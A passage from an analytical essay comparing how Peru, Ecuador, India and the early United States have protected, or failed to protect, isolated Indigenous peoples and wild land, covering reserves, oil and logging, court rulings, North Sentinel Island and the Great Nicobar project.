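In 2014 the government began converting the area into an Indigenous reserve under the 2006 law, and in 2016 an official study recommended expanding it. Neither the conversion nor the expansion was complete ten years later. In November 2026 the commission responsible for isolated peoples decided to review the study again instead of going ahead with the expansion. FENAMAD's vice president, Eusebio Rios Iviche, told AP that this could undo years of work, and Survival International accused the government of putting the Mashco Piro's territory up for sale. The Ministry of Culture, which oversees the protection of isolated peoples, did not respond to AP's request for comment.

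Ramon Rivero, who ran the government's office for isolated peoples in 2014, thinks the state should finish the expansion and consider compensating the companies. This seems fair, because the state gave them the concessions. Canales Tahuamanu also denies FENAMAD's accusation that it entered the reserve illegally for hardwood in 2022, and won a defamation case against the federation. Compensation would surely cost far less than closing Camisea. The government has left the Mashco Piro's land open to logging even though the timber is worth relatively little to the country.

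Buyers abroad put some pressure on the company. The Forest Stewardship Council, an international organisation that certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, had certified the concession. It suspended the certificate after the confrontations of 2024 and withdrew it permanently in 2025. Survival International says that logging in the region has continued. A company without a certificate may lose some customers, but it keeps its concession and can sell to buyers who don't require one.

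The Mashco Piro's neighbours have done most of the guarding. Julio Cusurichi, a former president of FENAMAD, said that the federation, the Yine and other local peoples had kept the control posts running for 25 years, according to La República's *Denuncian a Perú ante la Corte IDH por no proteger a pueblo* (2026). The Yine have their own reasons to do this, since they live where the Mashco Piro come out of the forest.

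Cusurichi was speaking at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which judges complaints against the Latin American states that accept its authority. In 2005 FENAMAD asked the Inter-American Commission, a separate body that examines cases first, for emergency protection, which the Commission granted in 2007. FENAMAD filed a full petition in 2011. In 2022 the Commission concluded that Peru had violated the rights of three peoples, including the Mashco Piro. Peru did not follow the Commission's recommendations, so the Commission sent the case to the Court in 2024. The Court heard it in Montevideo on 24 and 25 September 2026.

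Peru's lawyers argued there that the unfinished conversion of the reserve did not mean it was unprotected. They did not deny the risks FENAMAD described, but said that a risk does not by itself make a state responsible under international law. They said the Court should ask which dangers became real and what Peru did once it knew of them. This rule is sensible for ordinary accidents but works less well for isolated peoples, because an epidemic could kill many of them before any official knew it had started.

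### Unfinished reserves and new bills

Farther north, Indigenous organisations want Peru and Brazil to protect a single block of forest along their border, the Yavarí-Tapiche Territorial Corridor. It covers about 16 million hectares and includes Brazil's Javari Valley. Down To Earth's *Largest population of isolated communities in the Amazon under imminent threat* (2026) gives the main figures from a May 2026 report on the corridor by four organisations, three of them Indigenous. About two-thirds of the corridor's forest is in Brazil, and 90 per cent of that part has some kind of protected status. The Peruvian part is a patchwork of parks, established reserves and reserves that Indigenous organisations have proposed but the state has not created.

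Oil and gas blocks overlap more than a tenth of the corridor, including 1.7 million hectares of intact rainforest. Logging concessions cover another 500,000 hectares of intact forest on the Peruvian side, even though such concessions are illegal in proposed reserves. Oil and gas threaten about 12 per cent of the proposed reserves' area. These figures come from groups campaigning for the reserves, and they measure what the state has offered to companies better than they measure damage, because there may be no drilling or logging where the maps overlap. But a company with a licence has a reason to oppose a new reserve even if it has not started work.

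The report also warns about two proposed highways. One would run from Cruzeiro do Sul in Brazil to Pucallpa in Peru, through the Isconahua reserve. People usually build side roads off roads in the Amazon, so the damage would spread well beyond the route.

In a case at Peru's constitutional court, the Tribunal Constitucional, Peruvians have asked for the no-contact principle to be respected in two reserves that are still only proposed, Yavarí-Tapiche and Sierra del Divisor. By contrast, FECONACA, a federation of contacted Indigenous communities on the Curaray and Arabela rivers, sued to annul the state's recognition of isolated peoples in the proposed Napo-Tigre reserve. It also challenged the rules for consulting neighbouring communities when the state creates a reserve, according to a brief that a law faculty in Lima submitted (PUCP, 2024). These communities also have an interest in the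 forest, and those that live beside a reserve may lose land or income because of it.

Members of Congress have tried both to strengthen and to weaken Law 28736. One bill, the Congreso de la República's *Ley que modifica la Ley Nº 28736*, would have closed the exception for companies by allowing only the subsistence activities of the people inside a reserve. The bill did not succeed. The exception was still in force in September 2026, when a lawyer for the Mashco Piro's side described it in AP's *Peru faces human rights court over protections for isolated Indigenous peoples*.

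In November 2022 Jorge Morante Figari, a congressman from the party Fuerza Popular, introduced a bill to amend the law and the powers of regional governments. The Peruvian environmental-law society, SPDA (2023), wrote a legal opinion on the bill, which a congressional committee shelved in 2023. In August 2025 another congressman introduced a new bill to amend the law. SPDA's *Opinión Legal Proyecto de Ley N° 12215/2025-CR* (2025) reports that its aim was a "balance" between the peoples' rights and the sustainable use of natural resources to develop the Amazon. Two other 2025 bills could open all of Peru's natural protected areas to oil and gas, including 18 where isolated or recently contacted peoples live.

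Congress has also weakened its own oversight. Law 28736 requires the head of the responsible agency to report every year to the relevant standing committee. On 23 October 2025 Congress approved rules for its two new chambers that left out the committee on Indigenous peoples, according to La República's *Mirtha Vásquez propone crear Comisión de Pueblos Indígenas en el Senado* (2026). Two congressmen defended the omission as a way to save money. AIDESEP suspected the real aim was to pass laws against Indigenous rights more quickly.

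In November 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 0 to create a special committee on Indigenous and Afro-Peruvian peoples. Its sponsor, Mirtha Vásquez, described it in La República's *Pleno del Senado aprueba la creación de una Comisión Especial de Pueblos* (2026) as a stopgap until a standing committee returns. The vote shows that senators of several parties were willing to support oversight, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up timber or oil.

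### Ecuador's untouchable zone

The Tagaeri and Taromenane belong to the Waorani people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. After outsiders made contact with the Waorani in the 1950s, the Waorani split into several groups, and the Tagaeri and Taromenane stayed in isolation. They live partly by hunting and move through the forest in long seasonal cycles. Part of their land lies in Yasuní National Park, which the government established in 1979 over large oil deposits.

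In 1999 Ecuador created the Tagaeri Taromenane Intangible Zone and permanently banned oil extraction, logging and mining there. "Intangible" again means untouchable. But the government did not fix the zone's boundaries until 2007, so for eight years it was unclear exactly which land the ban covered. The 2007 decree also added a buffer zone ten kilometres wide, with limits on economic activity.

On paper this was stronger than Peru's law, because the ban inside the zone had no public-necessity clause. Its weakness was the boundary, because oil fields surrounded the zone and the isolated groups did not stay inside it. The private operator of the Armadillo field argued that it could go ahead despite evidence of isolated people nearby, because the field was outside both the zone and the buffer. Oil operations have since also spread into the buffer, according to Inside Climate News' *Landmark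 Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples’ Rights Strikes at Oil Industry*.

The most valuable block was Block 43, also known as ITT after its three oil fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave its oil in the ground if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion, about half of what he expected the oil to earn. Donors had paid in only about $13 million by 2013, when he dropped the plan. The government had set an unusually clear price for not drilling, and foreigners who valued the forest were unwilling to pay it.

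The National Assembly then declared oil extraction in Blocks 31 and 43 to be of national interest, which overrode the general ban on extraction in national parks. A state company began producing oil from Block 43 in 2016, after the government invested about $2 billion. The national oil company, Petroecuador, now runs the block. Ishpingo, the newest and most productive of the three fields, is also the closest to the buffer zone. In a 2024 report, the government noted signs of isolated people south of the block and acknowledged that the oil operations threatened their survival.

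### The killings of 2003, 2006 and 2013

Other people in the forest have killed many of the Taromenane. In 2003 a group of Waorani men attacked a Taromenane house and killed at least a dozen people, mostly women and children. Another attack followed in 2006 in an area where illegal loggers were working, but the number of deaths is uncertain. In March 2013 isolated people speared an elderly Waorani couple to death. Some weeks later a Waorani party killed perhaps 20 to 30 Taromenane in revenge.

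The attackers in 2013 also abducted two sisters, aged about six and two. Officials protected the girls' health but at first left them with the people who had killed their relatives, and let Waorani families separate them. One later became pregnant, and the state gave her treatment and medical examinations without considering her wishes.

The oil industry alone does not explain these attacks, since feuds among the Waorani are much older. But roads and logging camps brought more people, guns and money into the area and left the isolated groups less room to avoid their enemies. The police hardly investigated the first two attacks. A zone that kept out every oil worker would still have left the Taromenane in danger from their neighbours.

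### The vote on Yasuní's oil

The environmental group Yasunidos spent about ten years collecting signatures and fighting the electoral authorities for a referendum on Block 43. Ecuadorians voted on 20 August 2023, and almost 59 per cent chose to keep the oil in the ground. At the time the block produced about 55,000 barrels a day, or 11 per cent of national output. ABC Color's *Tribunal electoral de Ecuador rechaza demanda contra Yasunidos por referéndum petrolero* (2026) puts the state's income from it at about $1.2 billion a year and the value of its reserves at more than $13 billion over twenty years.

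The annual figure is about $60 a barrel, close to the full price of the oil, so the net gain to the state was probably smaller. It was still a lot of money for a country of about 18 million people. A majority of voters gave up a working oil field after the state had paid for the wells and pipelines, whereas many governments have protected forests that nobody was paying to exploit.

It is less clear how many of them voted yes for the sake of the Tagaeri and Taromenane. Someone could have done so because of the climate, the park's wildlife, the contacted Waorani or a dislike of the government. The cost to each voter was also small and uncertain, while the government would have to find $1.2 billion elsewhere.

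The Constitutional Court had ruled before the vote that the state must dismantle the site within a year if the measure passed. The government considered this unsafe and drew up a five-year plan, which was defensible given that it had 247 wells to close. It closed the first on 28 August 2024, just after the one-year deadline (Morales, 2024, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*).

Production figures are a better test of the plan than the number of announcements. The block produced an average of 1.2 million barrels a month in 2025, or about 40,000 a day, and output was level except for part of July, when a landslide damaged pipelines. On 5 September 2026 it produced 39,852 barrels, according to Infobae's *Una falla en un fusible paralizó 161 pozos* (2026). Daily output fell by more than a quarter after the vote, but the decline had stopped by 2025. Some of the drop may have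 come from ageing wells, which usually yield less over time.

The next day a fuse failed at one of the block's plants. The failure triggered an emergency stop in 161 wells and cut output by almost 25,000 barrels a day, more than output had fallen in the three years since the referendum. ABC Color's *Bloque petrolero en reserva amazónica de Ecuador recupera producción tras fallas* (2026) reports that Petroecuador had restored production by 10 September. The shutdown was an accident, and closing wells permanently takes more work than shutting them down for a few days, but the company still hurried to restore production that voters had told it to end.

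Petroecuador may even be adding wells in Block 43. *10 nuevos pozos petroleros en Ecuador aportan 19 521 barriles diarios* (El Comercio, 2026) gives Petroecuador's list of ten new wells for October 2026, which includes one named Ishpingo B-053. If the name refers to the Ishpingo field, the state was still drilling in the block more than three years after the vote.

Ecuador's electoral council accused three members of the campaign group Yasunidos of improperly taking part in the referendum campaign, and sought to fine them up to $35,000 and suspend their political rights for four years. An electoral tribunal rejected the complaint in February 2026. But in September the Constitutional Court left fines against two members in place, and the group said it would appeal to international bodies, according to Buitriago (2026), in *Ecuador*.

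### The judgment of March 2025

On 13 March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published its judgment in the case of the Tagaeri and Taromenane, its first on peoples in voluntary isolation. The judges held that any state measure affecting such peoples must start from the no-contact principle and respect for their choice to stay isolated. A state must take its own precautions against contact and also stop other people from undermining that choice (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, *For the first time, the I/A Court H.R. rules on the scope*, 2025). The second duty matters more in practice because the people who enter the forest are mostly loggers, oil workers and neighbours.

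The judges approved of the intangible zone and its buffer as a way to protect the peoples' land, but found that Ecuador had been slow to mark the boundary and had failed to keep intruders out. They held that these failures violated the peoples' rights to property, health, food and a dignified life, among others. International IDEA's *Ecuador* (2025) also mentions errors in the demarcation and the spread of drilling sites into prohibited areas.

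The Court found that before the killings of 2013, officials had known an attack was imminent and had not taken suitable measures to prevent revenge among the Waorani. It therefore held Ecuador responsible for failing to protect the victims' lives, although state agents had killed nobody. Ecuador admitted that it had not properly investigated the attacks of 2003 and 2006. Three of the seven judges disagreed with parts of the judgment.

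Precaution was central to the reasoning, according to *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle* (Auz, 2025). Under the precautionary principle, a government should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious harm. The principle suits isolated peoples unusually well because nobody can track exactly where a group like the Taromenane is without risking contact. If a company had to stop drilling only when someone proved the Taromenane were present, it could nearly always continue.

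EDF, an American environmental organisation, also points to the Court's account of how, for decades, Ecuador classified the Amazon as "vacant land" and promoted oil there, which led to land seizures, displacement and conflict.

The Court ordered Ecuador to carry out the referendum and prohibit oil extraction in Block 43. Reports differ on whether it also ordered Ecuador to expand the intangible zone. Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities* (2025) reported that it did. EcoAméricas' *Court finds Ecuador violated rights of isolated tribes* reported that the judges left expansion to further study, disappointing campaigners who wanted a direct order. The EcoAméricas account is more likely to be right, because the Court told Ecuador to set up a technical commission to track the groups' movements and assess whether the zone should grow.

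Ecuador missed the September 2025 deadline for creating that commission. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) reported that the country had also done little to improve protection and monitoring by March 2026, when those improvements were due. The public had seen no environmental monitoring report on the block for any period after April 2024. President Daniel Noboa had also merged the environment ministry into a new ministry that also handles energy, and reduced the human rights ministry to a department of another ministry. In November 2025 environmental defenders went back to court to demand that the government close the block.

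Human Rights Watch interviewed 13 Waorani leaders and community members to learn what the isolated groups might be experiencing. The interviewees described polluted rivers, dying animals and rashes after bathing. The interviews cannot establish how much of this the oil caused, but they are some of the best evidence available, because the Waorani drink from rivers in the same region and the Taromenane cannot report what is happening to them.

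### Who gained, and who tried to stop it

Logging in Madre de Dios benefits a few companies and their workers, and a government that cared much about the Mashco Piro could probably afford to buy the companies out. Camisea and Block 43 benefit many more people, through cheap electricity in Peru and the public budget in Ecuador, which gave voters a reason to defend them. Yet Ecuadorians voted by a wide margin against oil production in Block 43, while Peru's government has not finished a reserve that only a small industry has much reason to oppose. The size of the sacrifice seems to matter less than whether the people who profit can keep the decision inside ministries and committees, where they have influence.

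Ecuador's voters and judges have legally closed Block 43, but the state company, Petroecuador, still pumps about 40,000 barrels a day there. The Inter-American Court has no police and cannot seize an oil field. It can supervise compliance and embarrass a government, but that may have little effect when $1.2 billion a year is at stake. Petroecuador does publish its production, which helps campaigners because anyone can check whether the government is obeying.

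Nobody has put Peru's exception to a vote, and the Inter-American Court's ruling on the Mashco Piro could leave the main problem unsolved. If the court ordered Peru only to stop extraction inside the existing reserve, most of the land that FENAMAD identifies as the territory of isolated peoples would still lie outside the reserve. FENAMAD has therefore asked the court to order Peru also to finish the reserve and cancel large-scale projects throughout the Mashco Piro's ancestral land.

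## India and North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel Island is about 60 square kilometres of forest inside a coral reef, in India's Andaman Islands. Port Blair, the islands' capital, is some 50 kilometres to the east. The island's people, the Sentinelese, hunt, fish and gather, and speak a language that no outsider understands. Most estimates put their number between 50 and 200. Unlike Peru and Ecuador, which let companies into land they had closed to outsiders, India has kept everyone off North Sentinel since the 1990s, including its own anthropologists. But India plans to build a port, an airport and a town on another island, which is home to a people who mostly avoid outsiders, so its treatment of the Sentinelese may be a poor guide to how it treats isolated peoples in general.

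### From kidnapping to coconuts

Britain founded a penal colony at Port Blair in 1858. In January 1880 M. V. Portman, the officer in charge of relations with the Andaman peoples, took a large armed party to North Sentinel. His method, common in the colony, was to capture a few people, treat them well, and send them home with presents so that they would speak kindly of the British.

The islanders hid, and for several days Portman's men walked along their paths and through their empty villages. The party found an elderly couple and four children and took them to Port Blair, where all six quickly fell ill. The couple died. Portman sent the children back with presents, and nobody knows whether they also carried an infection home. He later admitted that the expedition had only made the islanders more frightened of and hostile to outsiders.

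After independence, India adopted the Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation of 1956. It lets the islands' administration declare tribal reserves, which outsiders may not enter without permission. North Sentinel became one of these reserves. Officials could still authorise their own visits, so the regulation did not commit the state to leaving anyone alone.

In 1967 Triloknath Pandit, an anthropologist who worked for the Indian government, landed on North Sentinel Island with about 20 people, including police and naval personnel. They followed footprints to a group of huts that the inhabitants had just left, and put down gifts. More visits followed over the next two decades, usually with coconuts, which do not grow on the island. Sometimes the islanders took the gifts, and sometimes they shot arrows. In 1974 an arrow hit the director of a film crew in the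 thigh. The visitors had left a live pig and a doll on the beach, and the islanders speared and buried both.

On 4 January 1991 some of the islanders put aside their bows, waded out to a government boat and took coconuts from the visitors' hands. Madhumala Chattopadhyay, an anthropologist who took part in that year's visits, recalled a young man aiming an arrow at the team until a woman pushed him and spoiled his shot. Pandit recalled that a boy drew a knife and gestured that he would cut Pandit's head off, so Pandit called for the boat and retreated.

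The government ended the regular visits a few years later, in the mid-1990s, even though the programme had finally achieved the friendly contact it had been attempting for 24 years. That contact made the risks more serious, because a team that handed coconuts to the islanders was more likely to infect them than one that left the coconuts on an empty beach. Officials also had no good reason to pursue friendly relations. The islanders evidently had enough to eat, and regular dealings with outsiders had harmed other Andaman peoples.

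Pandit also changed his mind. He had hoped that gifts would build trust, but came to think that the Sentinelese needed nothing from outsiders and that their wish to be left alone deserved respect. Like Possuelo in Brazil, he said this after a career spent making contact. But Pandit had unusually direct evidence of what the Sentinelese wanted, because they had threatened him in person and had sometimes turned their backs on his team and squatted, which he took as an insult.

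### Watching from a distance

Officials call the present policy "eyes on, hands off". Nobody, Indian or foreign, may go within five kilometres of the island. CTV News' *US tourist arrested for landing on forbidden Indian tribal island* reports that the ban is meant to protect the islanders from disease and preserve their way of life. Officials also want to prevent fights, which protects both visitors and the Sentinelese.

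The coast guard, navy and police patrol the surrounding sea. Officials occasionally circle the island by boor fly past it to check that people are still there. For the 2011 census they counted the 15 people they could see, which is a poor guide to the real population. India cannot tell from a distance whether the Sentinelese are increasing or dying out, so Walker and Hill's worry about small isolated groups applies here too.

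India does not prosecute the Sentinelese for killing intruders. The police may register a murder case against unknown persons, but they do not try to arrest anyone. Criminal law does not exempt the Sentinelese, so a future government could change this practice without asking parliament.

### A tsunami, two fishermen and a missionary

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed thousands of people in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands. The earthquake that caused it also lifted North Sentinel by a metre or more, which left parts of the reef dry and spoiled shallows where the islanders had fished. When a helicopter flew over to look for survivors, a man ran onto the beach and aimed his bow at it, and a photograph of him became famous. Officials concluded that the people had survived and landed no relief team. Brazil's exception for emergencies might well have justified landing one, but uninvited helpers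 could have brought disease to people who were apparently coping.

In January 2006 two men who had been fishing illegally near the island anchored for the night. Their boat drifted ashore, and the islanders killed them both. A coast guard helicopter went to recover the bodies but left without them after the islanders shot arrows at it. Nobody stood trial for the killings. The policy therefore harmed the dead men's families, and better patrols might have prevented that harm.

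John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, reached the island in November 2018. That August, to encourage tourism, the government had stopped requiring foreigners to hold a special permit for 29 islands, including North Sentinel. Landing there was still illegal under the 1956 regulation. It isn't clear that the change influenced Chau, who had been preparing for years and never asked for permission, but it was a careless signal about an island that was supposed to be closed.

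Chau paid fishermen to take him there at night, past the patrols. On one of his first landings, a boy shot an arrow that struck his Bible. He went back, and on 17 November the fishermen saw islanders dragging his body along the beach. Police approached by boat, saw men with bows, and withdrew. They arrested the fishermen and others who had helped him, and left the body where it was. The American government did not ask India to punish the islanders, and Chau's family publicly forgave them. India kept to its rule after a foreigner's death, but it faced much less diplomatic pressure than it might have.

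### The Polyakov case

On 29 March 2025 Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old YouTuber from Arizona, went to North Sentinel in a motorized inflatable boat. He had already tried twice, in October 2024 and January 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?*, he blew a whistle for about an hour to attract the islanders, then landed for around five minutes, left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, filmed himself and took some sand. Nobody came out to meet him. A fisherman noticed him as he returned, and the police arrested him two days later.

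A senior police officer told AP that meeting outsiders could endanger the tribe's survival. Polyakov answered that he had been vaccinated against influenza and measles and had never meant to make direct contact with anyone. His hour of whistling is hard to reconcile with the second claim, and the two vaccines do not cover the many other infections a healthy traveller can carry.

He faced up to five years in prison. He got bail on 27 April 2025, Vikramaditya reported, on condition that he stay in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands until the case ended. In December a court in Port Blair sentenced him to 25 days, which he had already spent in custody that April, according to Hahn's *Unkontaktierte Völker*. He told Hahn that jail was "not bad" and the food was good. He also paid a fine of 15,000 rupees, about $160. The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence in North Sentinel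 Island breach* reports that he then left for the United States. The authorities took his recordings, but he kept copies and published a video of the trip on 22 May 2026.

The punishment probably won't deter someone who wants an audience. Months stuck in the islands awaiting trial may have been worse than the sentence, but an ambitious YouTuber could treat that as part of the story. The case also exposed a gap in the patrols, because Polyakov reached the beach and a fisherman, not a patrol, spotted him.

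### The Great Andamanese

When the British settled at Port Blair, the Great Andamanese, a group of related tribes, probably numbered about 5,000. They fought the settlers, most famously in 1859, when they attacked the colony and lost to men with guns. The British then tried to win them over by setting up "Andaman Homes", which offered food, medicine and tobacco. The homes brought the tribes into close contact with soldiers, convicts and one another, and syphilis, measles and influenza spread. The 1901 census counted 625 Great Andamanese, and the 1961 count found 19. There are about 50 today, most of whom have some other ancestry.

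Portman helped run this system during the years he made his trips to North Sentinel. The Great Andamanese and the Sentinelese faced the same government, with the same weapons and ideas about "taming" islanders, but the Great Andamanese lived around the harbour the British wanted. If the British had built their port on North Sentinel, the Sentinelese would very likely have suffered the same fate.

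### The Jarawa and the trunk road

The Jarawa live in the forests of South and Middle Andaman, on the same islands as many of the settlers. For over a century they shot at loggers, hunters and anyone else who entered their territory. In the 1970s the Indian government began work on the Andaman Trunk Road through their reserve, to connect Port Blair with the towns farther north. The Jarawa attacked the workers, but the government built the road anyway. Meanwhile, anthropologists including Pandit were visiting other parts of the Jarawa's coast with gifts, as they did on North Sentinel.

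In 1996 villagers found a Jarawa teenager named Enmei with a broken leg. Doctors in Port Blair treated him for several months and sent him home. In October 1997 groups of Jarawa began to leave the forest unarmed and walk into nearby settlements. Many people credit Enmei's reports of good treatment, though the road, poaching and years of gifts may also have contributed.

Measles broke out among the Jarawa in 1999 and 2006. They had medical care nearby, and their population did not collapse as the Great Andamanese population had. Censuses counted 240 Jarawa in 2001 and 380 in 2011. Some of this increase may reflect better counting, but it supports Walker and Hill, since a newly contacted people with doctors nearby seems to have grown. The Jarawa also had a large reserve to return to, while the Great Andamanese had lost their land.

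On 7 May 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered the administration to close the parts of the road that ran through the reserve. The administration kept them open, arguing that people in the north depended on the road, and made vehicles travel in convoys with police escorts. Tourists joined the convoys to look at the Jarawa and threw them food. In 2012 a video of Jarawa women dancing for visitors caused a scandal, and early the next year the Court barred tourists from the road for several weeks. Residents needed a way to reach hospitals and markets, but the government could have put more ferries on the sea route long before it did. Instead it put the convenience of settlers and tour operators ahead of the Court's order.

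Pandit came to regret what contact had done to the Jarawa. Their experience gave officials a strong reason not to resume visits to North Sentinel, where the islanders' friendliness in 1991 could have led to similar harm.

### The Shompen and the Great Nicobar project

Great Nicobar lies at the southern end of the archipelago, near the entrance to the Strait of Malacca, the main sea route between the Indian Ocean and East Asia. It covers 920 square kilometres, about fifteen times the area of North Sentinel. The Shompen, nomadic hunter-gatherers, live in its interior. Survival International estimates that they number around 300 and that most remain uncontacted, according to National Herald's *Adani sponsorship at London Science Museum faces protest over Great Nicobar*. The Nicobarese, a larger people with long experience of trade and government, traditionally live on the coast. Several thousand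 settlers from the mainland have arrived since 1969.

In 2021 Narendra Modi's government proposed a container port at Galathea Bay on Great Nicobar, an airport for military and civilian use, a power plant and a new city. The project would cover 166 square kilometres of mostly forested land, nearly a fifth of the island. ČT24's *Indický projekt Velký Nikobar budí vášně. Potrápit může i Čínu* reports that the work has three phases, the first due by 2035 and the last by 2047. The island's population would rise from about 9,000 to 336,000 by 2055, or more than a thousand newcomers for every Shompen. The government also expects over a million visitors a year by then.

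Estimates of the Great Nicobar Project's cost and damage vary widely. The Indian Express's *Supreme Court refuses to intervene in pleas challenging Great Nicobar Project* puts the cost at about 720 billion rupees, while Hindustan Times' *Great Nicobar project* puts it at 920 billion. Khandekar and Nair (2026), in *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers*, give $9 billion. ČT24 reports an official estimate that the project would fell more than 700,000 trees. At a literary festival covered in Onmanorama's *Manorama Hortus* (2026), the environmental writer Pankaj Sekhsaria, a long-standing opponent of the project, said that independent scientists expect between three and ten million. Even the official number would mean clearing a large part of the forest where the Shompen live.

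At the Supreme Court in October 2026, Attorney General R. Venkataramani said for the government that there was "no loss of habitation" for the island's tribes, which include the Shompen, according to National Herald's *Why SC will not stay Calcutta HC proceedings on pleas against Great*. Even if no camp stands on the building site, the Shompen are nomads who use far more land than they sleep on, and the newcomers could still infect them.

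In February 2024, 39 scholars of genocide warned that the project could be a "death sentence" for the Shompen and would amount to genocide. The medical part of this warning has many precedents, beginning with the Great Andamanese. The legal part is more doubtful, because genocide requires intent to destroy a people, and the government says it intends to protect them.

In 2015 the administration adopted guidelines that gave the welfare of the Shompen priority over large development schemes. Great Nicobar also has a tribal reserve under the 1956 regulation, the same law that closes North Sentinel. The power to declare a reserve includes the power to redraw it, and the government plans to take part of the reserve for the project and add other land in exchange. Such an exchange can take away the valleys and streams that people use even if the total area stays the same.

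### Consent and the courts

Under India's Forest Rights Act of 2006, the government must settle the rights of forest peoples before it clears their land, and village assemblies must agree. On 18 August 2022, officials certified that they had done this on Great Nicobar. Barnabas Manju, the chairperson of the tribal council, disputes the certificate, saying that the assemblies that approved the clearance were settlers' assemblies with no Nicobarese present (The Indian Express, *Tribal leaders seek to be party to forest-rights case*).

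Manju signed a statement of no objection on 13 August 2022. He says he thought the meeting was routine, learned there that he was on the committee handling the matter, and lacked both the facts he needed and the authority to consent for his whole community. His signature helps the government's case, but he withdrew the statement in writing that November, long before major construction. He and other Nicobarese leaders also want to return to ancestral land on the coast, which their people left after the tsunami. Nobody has explained how the uncontacted Shompen could have consented.

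Meena Gupta challenged the approvals in the Calcutta High Court. She is a retired civil servant who headed the environment and tribal affairs ministries and helped draft the Forest Rights Act. The government objected that she lived in Hyderabad and had no standing to sue. The court rejected that objection on 6 May 2026, and on 5 October the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Joymalya Bagchi called the preservation of culture a fundamental right, and the judges wanted the security of the state kept separate from "commercial exploitation". These remarks are encouraging for the Shompen, but Raghav points out in *Great Nicobar project* that the order was procedural and did not settle whether the project is legal. An environmental tribunal had already upheld the project's clearance, with conditions.

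The High Court set the main hearing for 25 and 26 November. Before then, the government argued that the Nicobarese leaders were not "necessary or proper parties" to the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Nicobarese tribal leaders ‘not necessary or proper parties’ in Great Nicobar forest* (2026). The government had first objected that Gupta was an outsider, and then objected to the islanders taking part in a case about their own consent. If both objections had succeeded, it is hard to see who could have brought the challenge.

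The government has meanwhile approved a 130-billion-rupee airport (Bhatnagar 2026, *Great Nicobar Project*). In July 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Andaman LG Holds Meeting on Great Nicobar Project with MoEFCC* (2026) reported that officials expected at least one runway within three years. The Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, has registered interest in the port but does not have the contract. On 16 November the navy chief, Admiral Krishna Swaminathan, said a base near the strait would let India "dominate the sea lanes" (Asianet Newsable's *Navy Chief Highlights Great Nicobar Project Strategic Advantages*). At the festival in early December, Sekhsaria was still urging people to oppose the plan.

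### Arrows, land values and principle

The arrows of the Sentinelese keep outsiders away mainly because officials are unwilling to shoot back, although a popular explanation for the islanders' survival is that they fought everyone off. Their arrows have deterred fishermen and shortened many official visits, but the Great Andamanese and the Jarawa fought too, and neither stopped the state from building what it wanted. Portman's armed party moved freely around North Sentinel in 1880, and the Indian navy could take the island quickly. The arrows also make the islanders' refusal very hard to misread. Most of the Shompen avoid outsiders more quietly, which may make it easier for lawyers in Delhi to say that the project will not affect them.

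The value of the land better explains which peoples lost out. The British wanted the harbour at Port Blair, Indian administrators wanted a road through the Jarawa's forest, and the navy wants a base beside the Strait of Malacca. North Sentinel has no good harbour and does not obstruct anyone's plans. Its timber and fish are worth something, and tourists would surely pay to see it, but forgoing that income makes little difference to a country of India's size. The pattern is consistent, but four peoples are too few to prove a rule, and the British and Indian governments differed in many other ways.

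India had no pressing use for the island, but principle also seems to have shaped how the government treated it. A government that merely lacked interest would not need to patrol the island, and could have continued its cheap and popular coconut visits after 1991. It would also have had little reason to leave Chau's body on the beach. Officials acted as they did because they feared causing an epidemic and had come to accept that the Sentinelese wanted no visitors.

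Great Nicobar is a harder test of that principle, because India would have to give up a port and a military position that it badly wants. If the courts stopped the project, or moved it far enough from the Shompen to protect them, and the government obeyed, that would be much better evidence that India will show restraint even when it requires a large sacrifice. The administration's response to the 2002 order on the Jarawa road is a reason to watch what officials do as well as what the judges decide.

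## National parks and wilderness in the United States

When Yellowstone became the first national park in the United States in 1872, it seemed about as useless to the American government as North Sentinel Island now is to India. A congressional committee judged the land too high and cold for crops or cattle and unlikely to contain valuable minerals. Later laws and orders protected far more land, including some that oil and mining companies wanted. The American cases are therefore good evidence of which kinds of legal protection last when somebody powerful wants to remove them.

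### A park that seemed to cost nothing

The Act of 1 March 1872 set aside a tract of roughly 55 by 65 miles, mostly in what is now Wyoming, as a "public park or pleasuring-ground". It required the interior secretary to keep the timber, minerals and natural wonders in their natural condition, and to remove anyone who settled there without permission. CitizenSource's *Documents Respecting the Creation of Yellowstone National Park* reproduces the House Committee on the Public Lands' report recommending the bill. The committee promised that closing the land "takes nothing from the value of the public domain". It was more worried about entrepreneurs waiting for spring to fence in the geysers and charge admission, as others already did at Niagara Falls.

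The committee wanted the bill to pass, so it had a reason to play down the cost. But Congress acted as if the land was worth very little. It gave the park no money until 1878, and the first superintendent worked without a salary.

Jay Cooke, who was financing the Northern Pacific Railroad, supported the campaign for the park because he hoped tourists would ride his trains, according to the National Archives' *Act Establishing Yellowstone National Park (1872)*. The geologist Ferdinand Hayden, who had surveyed the region the year before, lobbied members of Congress with an album of photographs. Cooke's bank failed in 1873 and the railway didn't reach the park's edge for another ten years, but he was right that scenery could make money. Congress chose tourism over farming and private geyser shows, so it wasn't leaving the place alone.

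Parks were less secure when somebody found a more valuable use for them. In 1913 Congress let San Francisco dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, inside Yosemite National Park, to supply the city with water.

Yellowstone also needed guards. Poachers shot its elk and bison, and visitors broke pieces off the geysers as souvenirs. In 1886 Congress stopped paying for the civilian staff, so the interior secretary asked the army for help, and cavalry ran the park until 1918. At first the soldiers could do little more than expel poachers, because the 1872 Act set no criminal penalties. In March 1894, when the park had very few bison left, they caught Edgar Howell skinning some he had just shot. Newspaper coverage caused a scandal, and within two months Congress had made poaching in the park punishable by a fine or jail.

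### The people who lived and hunted there

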